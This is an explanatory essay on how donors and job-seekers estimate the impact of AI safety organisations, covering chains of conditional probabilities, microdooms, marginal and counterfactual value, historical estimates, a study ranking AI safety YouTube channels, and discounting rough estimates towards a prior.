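# Rough conditional-probability estimates of the impact of AI safety organisations

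## What a chain of conditional probabilities is and how it compares two organisations

AI safety organisations are groups, mostly non-profits, that try to lower the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI. Some study how to keep AI systems under human control. Others test new models for dangerous abilities, train researchers, or press governments for rules. It is hard to tell how well any of them is doing because nobody can count catastrophes that didn't happen. People who must choose between these groups therefore sometimes build a chain of conditional probabilities. They divide the path from a group's work to a safer world into steps, guess how likely each step is if all the earlier ones happen, and multiply the guesses. The result is a rough estimate, put together in minutes or days from personal guesses, without a dataset to determine the inputs.

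### Who makes these estimates, and why

Donors and professional grantmakers use such estimates to decide where to give, and job-seekers use them to decide where to work. The largest AI safety grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which spends mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it gave about $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give about $1 billion in 2026. The bulletin covers thirteen funders, whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to roughly $1.9 billion, up from less than $600 million in 2025. Both totals are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice where one funder gives through another. A few people decide where much of this money goes. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor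 Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz, around forty people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 from which they can approve quick grants.

Donors to global health can rely on GiveWell, a charity evaluator that draws on field trials to publish estimates of what its recommended programmes cost per life saved. AI safety has no equivalent. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked an online forum for anything of the form "$10 million to this group would reduce extinction risk by so much". Michael Dickens, who builds models to make such estimates, replied that nobody could produce one with anything near GiveWell's rigour. He said a very rough version was possible, but its inputs would be made up, readers would disagree widely about them, and changing them would radically change the result. He still thought people should put more work into quantifying their beliefs.

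Other replies in the thread help explain the gap. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and before that at GiveWell, noted that one of the studies GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, whereas a line of AI safety research can come into and go out of fashion within a few years. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, uses cost-effectiveness estimates, according to one of its staff. But a member of Manifund's team guessed that big funders have little incentive to publish theirs, since they get their money either way and publishing only exposes them to risk. Attempts to create a public evaluator have stayed small, and *GiveWell for AI safety lessons learned in a week* reports being "pretty unsure how to rank" the six groups then seeking donations.

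More people will soon face the choice, and with more money. In November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports estimates, made at $95 a share, that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock to charity and that the company's matching scheme would add roughly $53 billion. Two trading days later the price was below $88. The seven co-founders have separately promised 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but those pledges are not binding. Little of this money can move before spring 2027, when restrictions on selling start to lapse. Even then it may stay for years in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for paying out.

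Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that charities in global health and animal welfare are also approaching these donors, and that some are already expanding in preparation. Within AI safety, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* names donor advisers such as Coefficient Giving and Longview as likely channels, and suggests that groups calling for a pause in AI development will get little of the money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does not take money from AI companies or their executives. Still, a fortieth of the combined total of the employees' pledges and the match would equal everything that Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give in 2026.

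### The product rule

The probability of Y given X is the share of the cases where X happens in which Y happens too:

P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

Multiplying both sides by P(X) gives the probability that both events happen, and the same move adds a third event, Z:

P(X and Y and Z) = P(X) × P(Y given X) × P(Z given X and Y)

A chain can have any number of steps. The rule is exact and does not assume that the steps are independent, but each probability must be estimated as if the earlier steps had happened, which is easy to forget. Suppose a parliament passes an AI law in 20% of possible futures, and a regulator enforces such a law in 12% of all possible futures. The probability of enforcement given passage is then 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6. Someone who multiplies 0.2 by 0.12 gets 0.024 instead of the correct 0.12, because they have counted the difficulty of passing the law twice.

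### From probability to impact per dollar

A probability of success cannot rank two groups by itself, because the group more likely to succeed may be attempting something less valuable. Donors want to know expected impact, which is the sum over possible outcomes of each outcome's probability times its value. Some people in the field measure value in microdooms. One microdoom is a reduction of one in a million in the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. With about 8 billion people alive, one microdoom equals 8,000 lives in expectation if the catastrophe would kill everyone, not counting later generations. Using this unit, two people can compare their estimates for a particular group even if they disagree by many orders of magnitude about how many humans will ever live.

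Some disagreement about the future remains, though. Microdooms measure changes in the total probability of catastrophe over all time. If a group lowers the risk of the coming decade by 150 in a million, and humanity then has a 50% chance of getting through all later dangers, the total probability falls by only 75 microdooms.

In practice most people estimate a single route to success and set the value of every other outcome to zero. The sum then has one term, the probability of the whole route multiplied by the size of the effect at its end. A chain can therefore include a size as well as probabilities, such as the share of the risk that a new safety method removes. Because the chain counts only a route to success, it always gives a positive number. A route by which the group does harm, for example by speeding up AI development, needs its own chain with a minus sign in front. Dividing expected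 impact by the group's budget gives impact per dollar.

### Two invented groups

The two groups in this example and all the numbers are invented. Group A does technical research and spends $10 million. Group B works on policy and spends $1 million. "AI is dangerous" here means that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe unless work of this kind prevents it.

| Step | Group A (research) | Group B (policy) |
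|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The work can matter | 0.3 (agenda is relevant) | 0.5 (political opening comes) |
| The group succeeds | 0.05 (research works) | 0.01 (law passes because of the group) |
| Others act on it | 0.5 (developers adopt the method) | 0.6 (regulator enforces the law) |
| Share of the risk removed | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Expected impact | 150 microdooms | 30 microdooms |
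| Expected impact per $1 million | 15 microdooms | 30 microdooms |

For group A, the chance that AI is dangerous is 0.2, and the chance that it is dangerous in a way the group's research agenda addresses is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Multiplying by 0.05 for the chance of success gives 0.003, and multiplying that by 0.5 for the chance of adoption gives 0.0015. When all four conditions hold, the method removes a tenth of the danger, so the group lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.00015, or 150 in a million. The same calculation for group B gives 0.00003, or 30 in a million.

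Group A therefore does five times as much good in total but costs ten times as much, so group B does twice as much good per dollar (30 to 15). A job-seeker might divide by the number of employees instead. If group A employs 25 people and group B employs 6, the chains give 6 microdooms per employee for A and 5 for B, which puts A ahead. Both divisions are reasonable, because a donor's scarce resource is money and a job-seeker's is working years.

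### Steps that cancel

Both chains begin with the same 0.2. In the ratio of the two results it stands once above the line and once below, and it drops out:

(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.05 / $1 million) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 / $10 million) = 2

Replacing both 0.2s with 0.9, or with 0.001, still gives a ratio of 2. A donor who has already decided to give to one of these two groups therefore doesn't need to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is among the most disputed numbers in the field.

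The position is quite different for a donor who is choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, because the net charity's chain has no such step in it. Suppose that nets save one life for every $5,000, which is about what the best global health charities manage, so that $1 million saves 200 people. Converting microdooms into the expected lives of people alive today gives this comparison:

| Probability that AI is dangerous | Group A, lives per $1 million | Group B, lives per $1 million | Nets, lives per $1 million |
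|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 120,000 | 240,000 | 200 |
| 0.002 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 0.0001 | 60 | 120 | 200 |

Group B saves twice as many lives as group A in every row. Both groups go from being far ahead of the nets to clearly behind them. The size of the lead in the first row should not be taken too seriously, because all the other steps are invented too. But the pattern holds for any numbers. A step that both groups share can determine whether to give to AI safety at all without affecting which group should get the money.

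Cancellation fails when the two groups help in different scenarios. Suppose that group A's research needs ten years to produce results, so it helps only if dangerous AI arrives late, and that group B's law would take effect within two years but be obsolete after ten, so it helps only if dangerous AI arrives early. The chains then have different first steps: the probability that AI is dangerous and late for group A, and the probability that it is dangerous and early for group B. If the 0.2 divides into 0.12 late and 0.08 early, group A achieves 9 microdooms per $1 million and group B achieves 12. If it divides into 0.16 late and 0.04 early, group A achieves 12 and group B achieves 6. The ranking reverses even though the overall probability of danger is 0.2 in both cases. A donor choosing between such groups therefore needs to estimate when AI will become dangerous, even if all the candidates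 work on AI safety.

A less visible problem is that the first step cancels only if changing it leaves the later steps unchanged, and often the reason for changing it affects them too. Someone who puts the danger at 0.8 because AI systems look extremely hard to control also has reason to doubt that control research will work. This person might lower group A's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.01 while leaving group B's steps as they were. Group A then comes out at 12 microdooms per $1 million and group B at 120, so group B's lead grows from a factor of two to a factor of ten. The two donors' disagreement extends beyond the shared step to their whole picture of how AI will go.

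In the thread that Trazzi started, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said he thought a single ranking for everybody was doomed because donors differ on fundamental points. He suggested that it might be more productive to state a set of assumptions first, and then estimate what an extra million dollars would do if they were true. Within one worldview, the two organisations share more of the steps, so more of them cancel. But a donor who is torn between worldviews still has to weigh them against each other, and needs the disputed probabilities to do so.

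### The next dollar and the next worker

The figures of 15 and 30 are averages, calculated by dividing the total good a group does by its total spending. A donor's gift adds to the existing budget, so marginal impact, meaning what the next dollar or worker adds, should guide the gift. Suppose group B's first $1 million pays for the people who know the relevant legislators, and a second $1 million would pay for more staff to press for the same law. If the second million raises the chance that the law passes because of the group from 0.01 to 0.012, it yields 6 microdooms. Group B would still have the better average, but a further million would do more good at group A, provided that group A could use it about as well as its earlier funding.

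It is easy to miss this distinction when estimating the value of a career in AI safety, because the natural approach is to credit the whole field with some effect and divide by the number of people in it. Suppose that 1,000 people together lower the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points, which is 20,000 microdooms, or 20 per person. A student who takes 20 as the effect of joining assumes that 500 people would have achieved only half as much as 1,000. This usually overestimates the newcomer's effect, because the first 500 will have taken many of the most promising problems and probably achieved well over half of the total reduction.

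A common model of this assumes that each doubling of the field removes the same amount of risk, c. The field's total effect then grows with the logarithm of its size, N, and one more person adds about c / (N × ln 2), where ln 2 is roughly 0.69. Growing from one person to 1,000 takes about ten doublings. Dividing the two percentage points equally among them gives c = 0.002, so the next person adds 2.9 microdooms, a seventh of the average per person.

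The gap between the marginal figure and the average depends on how the field's effect built up as it grew. If the early workers achieved little and the last doubling alone brought half of the total effect, then c is 0.01 for that doubling and the next person adds about 14 microdooms, not far below the average of 20. Returns can even increase for a while if a field needs a certain size before it makes progress. The objection to dividing by headcount is sound, but the correction might be a factor of seven or hardly anything, because there is no good data on how returns change with the field's size.

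Expected growth in funding also affects the marginal value of a donation. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, concluded that if certain charities will receive a great deal of money next year, an individual's dollars are worth more to them now. A gift of $100,000 is a tenth of a group's budget when it has $1 million to spend, and a hundredth once it has $10 million. The argument is weaker if the large donations arrive late or go elsewhere.

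### What would have happened anyway

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the organisation or donation and what would have happened without it. The invented example accounts for this in group B's chain but not in group A's. Group B's third step is the chance that the law passes *because of* the group. If the law had a 20% chance without the group and has a 21% chance with it, the right entry is 0.01, not 0.21. Group A's third step is the chance that its research works, with no deduction for the chance that another laboratory would have found the same method in time. If that chance is 30%, the deduction lowers group A's figure from 15 microdooms per $1 million to 10.5. A group can look better merely because its chain leaves this deduction out, so it helps to check that both chains make it in the same way before comparing them.

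The same question arises for the gift itself, because another donor might fund the group anyway. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, an exercise on 18 AI safety proposals open in July 2026, therefore had forecasters include a gift of $0 among the amounts they considered for each proposal. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody else would give group B its $1 million. The donation then has only a 40% chance of making a difference to group B, and the expected 30 microdooms shrink to 12, which is less than the 15 that group A offers if nobody else would fund it. This assumes that the other donor keeps the money if group B is already funded. If that donor gives it to group A instead, the original gift also adds a 60% chance of 15 microdooms there, or 9 in expectation, which brings its total to 21.

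## The case for multiplying rough numbers and acting on the result

Someone who gives $10,000 to one AI safety group rather than another acts as if the money will do more good there. People who favour multiplying rough numbers argue that every donation therefore implies a forecast, and that a donor who refuses to write numbers down still relies on the forecast but makes it harder to examine. If one person writes 0.05 for the chance that a group's research works, a colleague who would have written 0.005 can see where they disagree, and the figure can be changed as evidence comes in. A choice between two groups implies only a ranking, not how far apart they are, but a donor with thirty proposals and money for five will find it hard to rank them consistently without some kind of number.

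### Made-up numbers against intuition

Scott Alexander's essay *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (Slate Star Codex, 2013) is a well-known defence of this practice. In it, a student refuses to estimate the chance that a computer will break down in a given month, because any figure would be invented. Alexander replies that an invented figure of 5% is still informative. If the true figure is 20%, 5% is wrong by a factor of four, but it is a better guide than a random percentage between 0 and 100.

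Few donors choose at random, though, so rough estimates should be compared with intuition. Alexander uses a textbook problem about breast cancer screening, in which 1% of the women tested have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and it gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. A woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors guess about 80%. Suppose a doctor knows how accurate the test is but has forgotten how common the disease is. If she guesses 3%, Bayes' theorem gives 20%. Even if she guesses 10%, which is ten times too high, it gives 48%, which is still closer to the truth than her intuition. Alexander also cites an experiment in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

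Rough estimates are more reliable in the screening problem than in AI safety, because the doctor has the right formula and good figures for two of the three inputs, and has to guess only the third. In a chain of conditional probabilities about an AI safety group, nearly every input is a guess, and so is the choice of which steps to include.

Alexander recommends made-up models as a second opinion to intuition, not a replacement for it, because they make different mistakes, though they have no common sense. He concedes that explicit calculation can lead people to give everything they own to a crazy cult, which intuition is good at avoiding. One commenter objected that anyone who invents numbers has a duty to check how changing them affects the conclusion. Another said that a figure like 0.05 sounds as if it came from a technical manual, whereas "a fairly small chance" would not mislead anyone.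 Alexander agreed that people should label made-up numbers as made up, and should invent them only where this causes smaller errors than intuition does. The second condition is sensible but hard to apply to AI safety, because nobody knows the size of either error.

Rough numbers are most useful when the options differ greatly in value. Another essay on Slate Star Codex compares the good that doctors do at work with the good they could do by donating. By GiveWell's figures, a doctor who earns $150,000 and donates a tenth of it could buy about 300 years of healthy life each year, much more than the medical work adds. Estimates of what a doctor achieves are poor, but any believable figure leads to the same conclusion. The first people to estimate the value of AI safety donations thought they had found a difference at least as large.

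### Lives per dollar

Anna Salamon gave one of these early estimates in a talk at the Singularity Summit in 2009. The Singularity Institute, which ran the summit, was a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, records the steps of Salamon's chain:

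| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humanity builds advanced AI before something else destroys it | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills everyone | 80% |
| People manage to create safeguards | 40% |
| Current work is what saves humanity | 30% |

The product is a little over 7%, and 7% of the 7 billion people then alive is about 500 million lives. According to a transcript posted under a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011), Salamon told the audience that $100 of funding was worth "something like 800 lives". That is eight lives per dollar, which matches the 500 million figure if the whole effort costs a little over $60 million and every dollar counts equally. It is therefore an average, not an estimate of what an additional dollar would achieve. Readers later disagreed about whether Salamon meant funding for the institute or for safe AI in general.

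Salamon warned the audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it simplified a lot, and advised them to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she also said the bargain seemed robust, and that less favourable assumptions about how AI would arrive might make it ten times smaller. Some years later she wrote that her estimate had come down but was still high, and that she would not call any particular calculation robust. By then the number had circulated without the warning. In the 2011 thread, Peter Wildeford promised to give to the institute if the claim was true. Another commenter thought a calculation with such a result was probably wrong. This is an argument from a prior, which is what one believes about such charities before looking at the estimate.

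Writing down the steps made it possible to correct and extend the estimate. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) misread the 7% as the chance that the world would end. In the recorded steps, the chance that AI arrives and would kill everyone without safeguards is 64%, and 7% is the chance that current work prevents this. The LessWrong poster split the chain into two scenarios, one in which intelligence is a clean concept open to mathematical proof (20%) and one in which it is messy and depends on its surroundings (60%). The estimated contributions of safety work in these scenarios were roughly equal, at 1.4% and 1.8%. But the poster feared that research designed for the clean scenario could do harm in the messy one, for instance by discouraging work on making messy AI safe. The poster therefore thought it more valuable to find out which scenario was real than to refine any of the percentages,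 and was happy for other people to make them all much smaller.

Two years after Salamon's talk, participants in a training camp on rationality spent an evening on a simpler model, which one of them published as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011). They supposed that one researcher, chosen at random from the whole field, will have the insight that makes advanced AI possible, and that humanity survives if and only if this researcher takes safety seriously. A hundred good papers about safety would win over some of those who are not yet convinced. The risk removed per dollar is then

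A × R / (100 × C)

where A is the risk from AI, R is the share of researchers whom a hundred papers would convince, and C is the cost of one paper. The post puts A at 10%, R at 30% and C at $100,000, which is the cost of employing a graduate student for a year. The formula gives 3 × 10⁻⁹ per dollar. Multiplied by 7 billion people, that is 21 lives per dollar, but the post reports "a little over two". None of the commenters in the long thread below it mentions the slip.

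They did notice that steps were missing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied that caring about safety does not give a researcher the ability to build safe AI, which may require a completely different design. He thought the most one could hope for from many converts was that they would give up their project, and then the next team would destroy the world a little later. Salamon did not expect anything near a 30% gain in safety from convincing 30% of researchers, because safety also depends on know-how, sound judgement and people outside research. She was still glad to see explicit models published where others could criticise them. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had been at the camp, objected to the random choice because commercial and military competition rewards speed, so a reckless team is more likely than a careful one to finish first. He added that the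 same optimistic assumptions would inflate estimates for other strategies, including the institute's own plan to build safe AI with a small team.

One reply to Yudkowsky accepted that the model overestimated the effect, but denied that it did so by orders of magnitude. Another commenter divided the estimate by 10 because a converted researcher might not get safe AI built first, and by 30 because most converts would not be careful in the right way. These discounts reduce the correct figure of 21 lives per dollar to 0.07, or one life for about $14, which is still hundreds of times cheaper than saving a life with malaria nets at $5,000. A third commenter asked where the 10% risk had come from, and proposed 0.000001% instead. With that figure, and before any other discount, the model gives one life for about $480,000, nearly 100 times the cost of saving one with nets.

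The thread therefore supports half of what defenders of rough numbers promise. People found the weak steps and suggested values for some of them, but they came no closer to agreeing on a figure. One reader concluded that very smart people can check a simple model for errors and still be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### The value of one more worker

The Global Priorities Project, which studied how to choose between causes, tried to make these estimates easier with an online calculator. It takes three inputs: the total existential risk from AI, the share of that risk that doubling the safety research community would avert, and the size of that community by the time risky systems arrive. Suppose the risk is 10%, doubling the community averts 5% of it, and 5,000 people will be working on the problem. Doubling then reduces the risk by half a percentage point, or 5,000 microdooms, an average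 of one for each of the 5,000 people added. If returns diminish with the logarithm of the field's size, the next person to join averts about 1.4 microdooms.

The calculator's makers expected its answers to be within a few orders of magnitude of the truth. They thought people have better intuitions about the calculator's inputs than about the chance that one career will avert a catastrophe. One user replied that they were now confused about two things instead of one. Another objected that people who start early may count for more than those who join a large field late, and the makers guessed that this would change the answer by less than a factor of ten. They also suggested a threshold of one in 10 billion for a career's chance of averting catastrophe. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a large influence on the future, so a career with a much lower chance is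 probably a poor use of one person's share of that influence. One microdoom, a one in a million chance, is 10,000 times that threshold.

A 2023 calculation estimated the same quantity with several simple models, all for a field of about 350 people. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the field's size, and a field of ideal size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, one more career averts 49 microdooms. If the benefit grows linearly, and growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 points, one more career averts 10. The remaining model covers people already in the field and assumes that the best tenth produce 90% of the effect. If all 350 together lower the risk by 10 points, the median worker averts 31 microdooms and the mean is 286. The author concluded that an extra professional averts at least one microdoom under every model. One microdoom equals 8,000 present lives,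 which would cost $40 million to save at $5,000 each.

The models' agreement offers limited reassurance because they vary the shape of the curve but all keep the most important assumption, a reduction of 10 or 20 percentage points. Someone who expects a reduction of only 0.1 percentage points gets about 0.25 microdooms from the logarithmic model and 0.1 from the linear one. People still build calculators of this type, such as *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, which converts a career into an equivalent donation to GiveWell's charities.

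### Ranking YouTube channels

All these estimates put a value on a dollar or a worker in AI safety generally, so they cannot help a donor choose between organisations. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) tried to compare organisations directly, as early work towards a GiveWell for AI safety. They began with video because its output is public and comes with statistics, whereas outsiders see little of policy work and find research hard to assess. Chen said it was good to have some made-up numbers even if the estimates weren't perfect.

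Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing by cost gives the number of such minutes per dollar. Every step uses a quantity rather than a probability, and a channel's owner can look up the first three. Abramovitch and Chen used creators' own data where they sent it. For the other channels, they used a script to collect views and video lengths, and assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video. They counted unpaid work as a cost at the creator's market wage, so that channels would not look more efficient because their creators took no salary, and subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from costs.

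Abramovitch chose the three Q weights by judgement, after watching many of the videos and talking to Chen and others. Qa is the quality of the audience. A random member of the world's population counts as 1, and an audience of only the US president might count as a billion. Every channel got at least 2, because people with an internet connection and time to watch such videos have more influence than the global average. Robert Miles, who has made AI safety videos for about ten years, got 12. Abramovitch had asked around 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, and all of them named Miles first. Three told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

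Qf stands for fidelity, meaning how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is. The average Miles video counts as 1, and a channel gets 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of Miles. No other channel scored higher than 0.5. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message fits the evaluator's values. Someone who most wants viewers to move into AI safety careers, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause and −1 to one calling for the fastest possible development. Abramovitch and Chen published the spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own weights.

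They estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $1 million for Miles, or about 32 minutes per dollar. An audience weight of 12 and full marks for fidelity and message raise that to roughly 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Good channels generally delivered 150 to 300. By comparison, a dollar would pay for 10 ordinary minutes of somebody's time at the average world wage of $6 an hour, or for about 8 minutes of YouTube advertising. AI Species and The Cognitive Revolution, two channels that earn money from their content, ranked near the top, as did well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations had the most views but ranked eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined. Doom Debates, a debate show, was third from the bottom. Chen was more confident in this ranking than in any view of what a quality-adjusted minute is worth.

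Within days, Miles wrote that his grants came to about $300,000 and that the estimate left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile, which account for most of his viewing time. By his count, Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen answered that the $1 million cost was meant to include years of unpaid work. Even at that cost, counting the Computerphile videos makes Miles about four times as cost-effective as they had estimated.

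Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos, found his TikTok clips listed at 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar and calculated 389. He used a cost of $8,000, which covered the four weeks of his grant. Abramovitch insisted on about $26,000, since Trazzi had posted clips for thirteen weeks at a stated rate of $2,000 a week. The difference in cost explains only a factor of three. Most of the gap arose because the listed figure was based on far too few viewer-minutes. Trazzi also raised the combined quality weight of his YouTube channel from 0.2 to 2.7, and that of his clips from 0.1 to 1. He had first given the clips a fidelity of 0.9, but halved it after Neel Nanda doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much, and after seeing that The Cognitive Revolution had only 0.5.

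This is the kind of correction that explicit numbers are supposed to allow, and it worked best for costs and viewing figures, where somebody had records. The weights changed too, but the people proposing the changes had an interest in the result. Abramovitch said that creators in general wanted him to use methods that gave them better numbers. Trazzi had offered to help fix the data if they delayed publication, but they declined because they had little time and preferred to take corrections in public. As a result, for some days donors could read a figure for his clips that was wrong by about a factor of seven, even accepting Abramovitch's view of the cost.

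### Is watch time impact?

One commenter raised a more basic objection to the unit, comparing viewer-minutes to the number of malaria nets a charity hands out, when what matters is how many people escape malaria. Watching a video does nothing about AI risk unless the viewer then changes career, gives money, or puts pressure on a politician. Trazzi pointed to Siliconversations, a channel missing from the original list. One of its videos, devoted entirely to getting viewers to email their representatives, led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. A Rational Animations video made with the same campaign group had 1.4 million views and produced fewer emails. The Siliconversations video therefore produced at least 17 times as many emails per view, a difference that the viewing figures alone would not have shown.

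Abramovitch agreed that the goal was action and called viewer-minutes an imperfect proxy for engagement. Emails are also a narrow measure, since a career change may come years after a video and, as Chen noted, videos also help by introducing people to the topic and informing those who already work on it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about AI risk, has tried to measure impact more directly with surveys. Its founder reported that on average 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing its media work. This doesn't show that the risk fell, but it measures a step that Abramovitch and Chen's formula leaves to the quality weights.

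Minutes watched may be a poor measure even of attention. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour in depth, although the longer video collects more minutes. He argued that short videos scored poorly because of the choice of unit. Abramovitch wasn't sure which of the two he preferred, but was fairly confident that he would choose 5 or 6 million viewers of the hour over the 100 million. If a viewer's value is proportional to a power of minutes watched, his answers imply an exponent of about 0.9, close to the exponent of 1 he had used. Michael Dickens thought the logarithm of minutes was about right, which would mean that about 17 million viewers of the hour were needed to match the 100 million.

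Abramovitch defended his view by asking when anyone had acted because of a video shorter than a minute. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, added that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less per view for short videos, which suggests they have little influence on what people do. Matt Brooks replied that hardly anyone acts on a long video either. In his view, short clips reach people who have never heard of the problem and lead the platform to show them more about it, while many podcast viewers are already convinced.

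Dickens recalculated the ranking without quality weights, once by views per dollar and once by the geometric mean of views and viewer-minutes per dollar, each relative to the average channel:

| Channel | Views per dollar | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
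| The Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Miles drops towards the bottom without his audience weight of 12, and the TikTok clips move from a very low score to first place when ranked by views. However one counts, AI Species does well and Doom Debates does badly, although the host of Doom Debates objected that a young channel's value lies mostly in its future growth. Abramovitch and Chen did not want the ranking to cause large shifts in funding. A donor who cares about present reach could still use it to choose between AI Species and Doom Debates. How the TikTok clips compare depends on how much a viewer's later minutes are worth relative to the first.

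## The case for discounting rough estimates towards a prior

Some people might doubt Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar because charities rarely achieve so much. They would be weighing her estimate against a prior. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, turned this doubt into a general argument in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued that donors should not take an estimate at face value even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. Estimates of what a charity achieves are noisy, so when one is far above what such charities usually achieve, a large error is often more likely than an extraordinary charity.

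Karnofsky's simplest example is a choice between two restaurants, one with 3 reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the 200 reviews. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate had a formula for such cases that in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

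Donors who pick the highest estimate don't discount it for being rough. Karnofsky thought this gave charities a bad incentive to choose a field with impressive theoretical estimates and keep quiet about their own results. He also thought it gave donors no reason to investigate further.

### Weighting each source by its precision

An estimate of a charity's impact doesn't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of its error instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose the true values of charities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate X has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation e. The best guess is then an average of m and X in which each counts in proportion to one over its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

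(m / s² + X / e²) / (1 / s² + 1 / e²)

The same formula can be written as m + w × (X − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²) is the weight on the estimate. Moving the estimate towards the prior is called shrinkage. In Karnofsky's illustration, the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimate is 10. If the error also has standard deviation 1, the best guess is 5. If the error has standard deviation 10, the best guess is about 0.1, which is close to the prior mean.

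Karnofsky used this result to argue against the common practice of multiplying a huge estimate by a small number to be cautious. Suppose a donor assumes a 99.99% chance that an estimate X is worthless. The remaining value, 0.0001 × X, still grows without limit as X grows. This leaves the donor open to what Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic if refused. The stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the small chance that the threat is real. If the error is instead as large as the estimate, so that e = X, the formula gives X / (X² + 1), and beyond a certain point a larger estimate lowers the best guess. The best guess is 0.5 for an estimate of 1, about 0.1 for an estimate of 10, and 0.01 for an estimate of 100.

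A follow-up post, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, extends the model to several estimates. If K independent estimates all equal X, and each has a standard error of X, the best guess is K × X / (X² + K). This is at most 0.5 with one estimate, 1 with four and 5 with a hundred. Karnofsky thought that several calculations about one charity would rarely be independent, because they tend to share data and simplifications, so he preferred to check a charity's story from many angles.

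Whether the best guess falls at high values of X depends on how fast the error grows. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the donor group Giving What We Can, asked whether the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested half of X or the square root of X instead. With half of X, the best guess still peaks and falls, but the peak comes at a higher value of X. With the square root, the best guess becomes X / (1 + X), which never falls but never exceeds 1. Karnofsky defended proportional growth because it keeps the chance that the charity is no better than average at 16%, whatever the estimate, which he thought was realistic for rough calculations.

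### The optimiser's curse

Comparing many organisations adds a further problem, because the highest estimate tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for business decisions. Suppose three AI safety groups each achieve exactly 10 microdooms per $1 million, and a donor estimates each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 4. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 13.4 because it is the one with the largest upward error. With thirty equally good groups, the highest estimate averages about 18.

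If three options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error in the estimates. It is smaller when the options differ in true value, but a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007) shows that it shrinks more slowly than they first calculated. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the donor picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations on average, not the 0.22 given in the original paper.

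In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse leads people to expect too much from the option they choose, not to choose badly. This is true when all the estimates are equally noisy, because shrinkage then moves them all by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The donor should still choose the group with the highest estimate.

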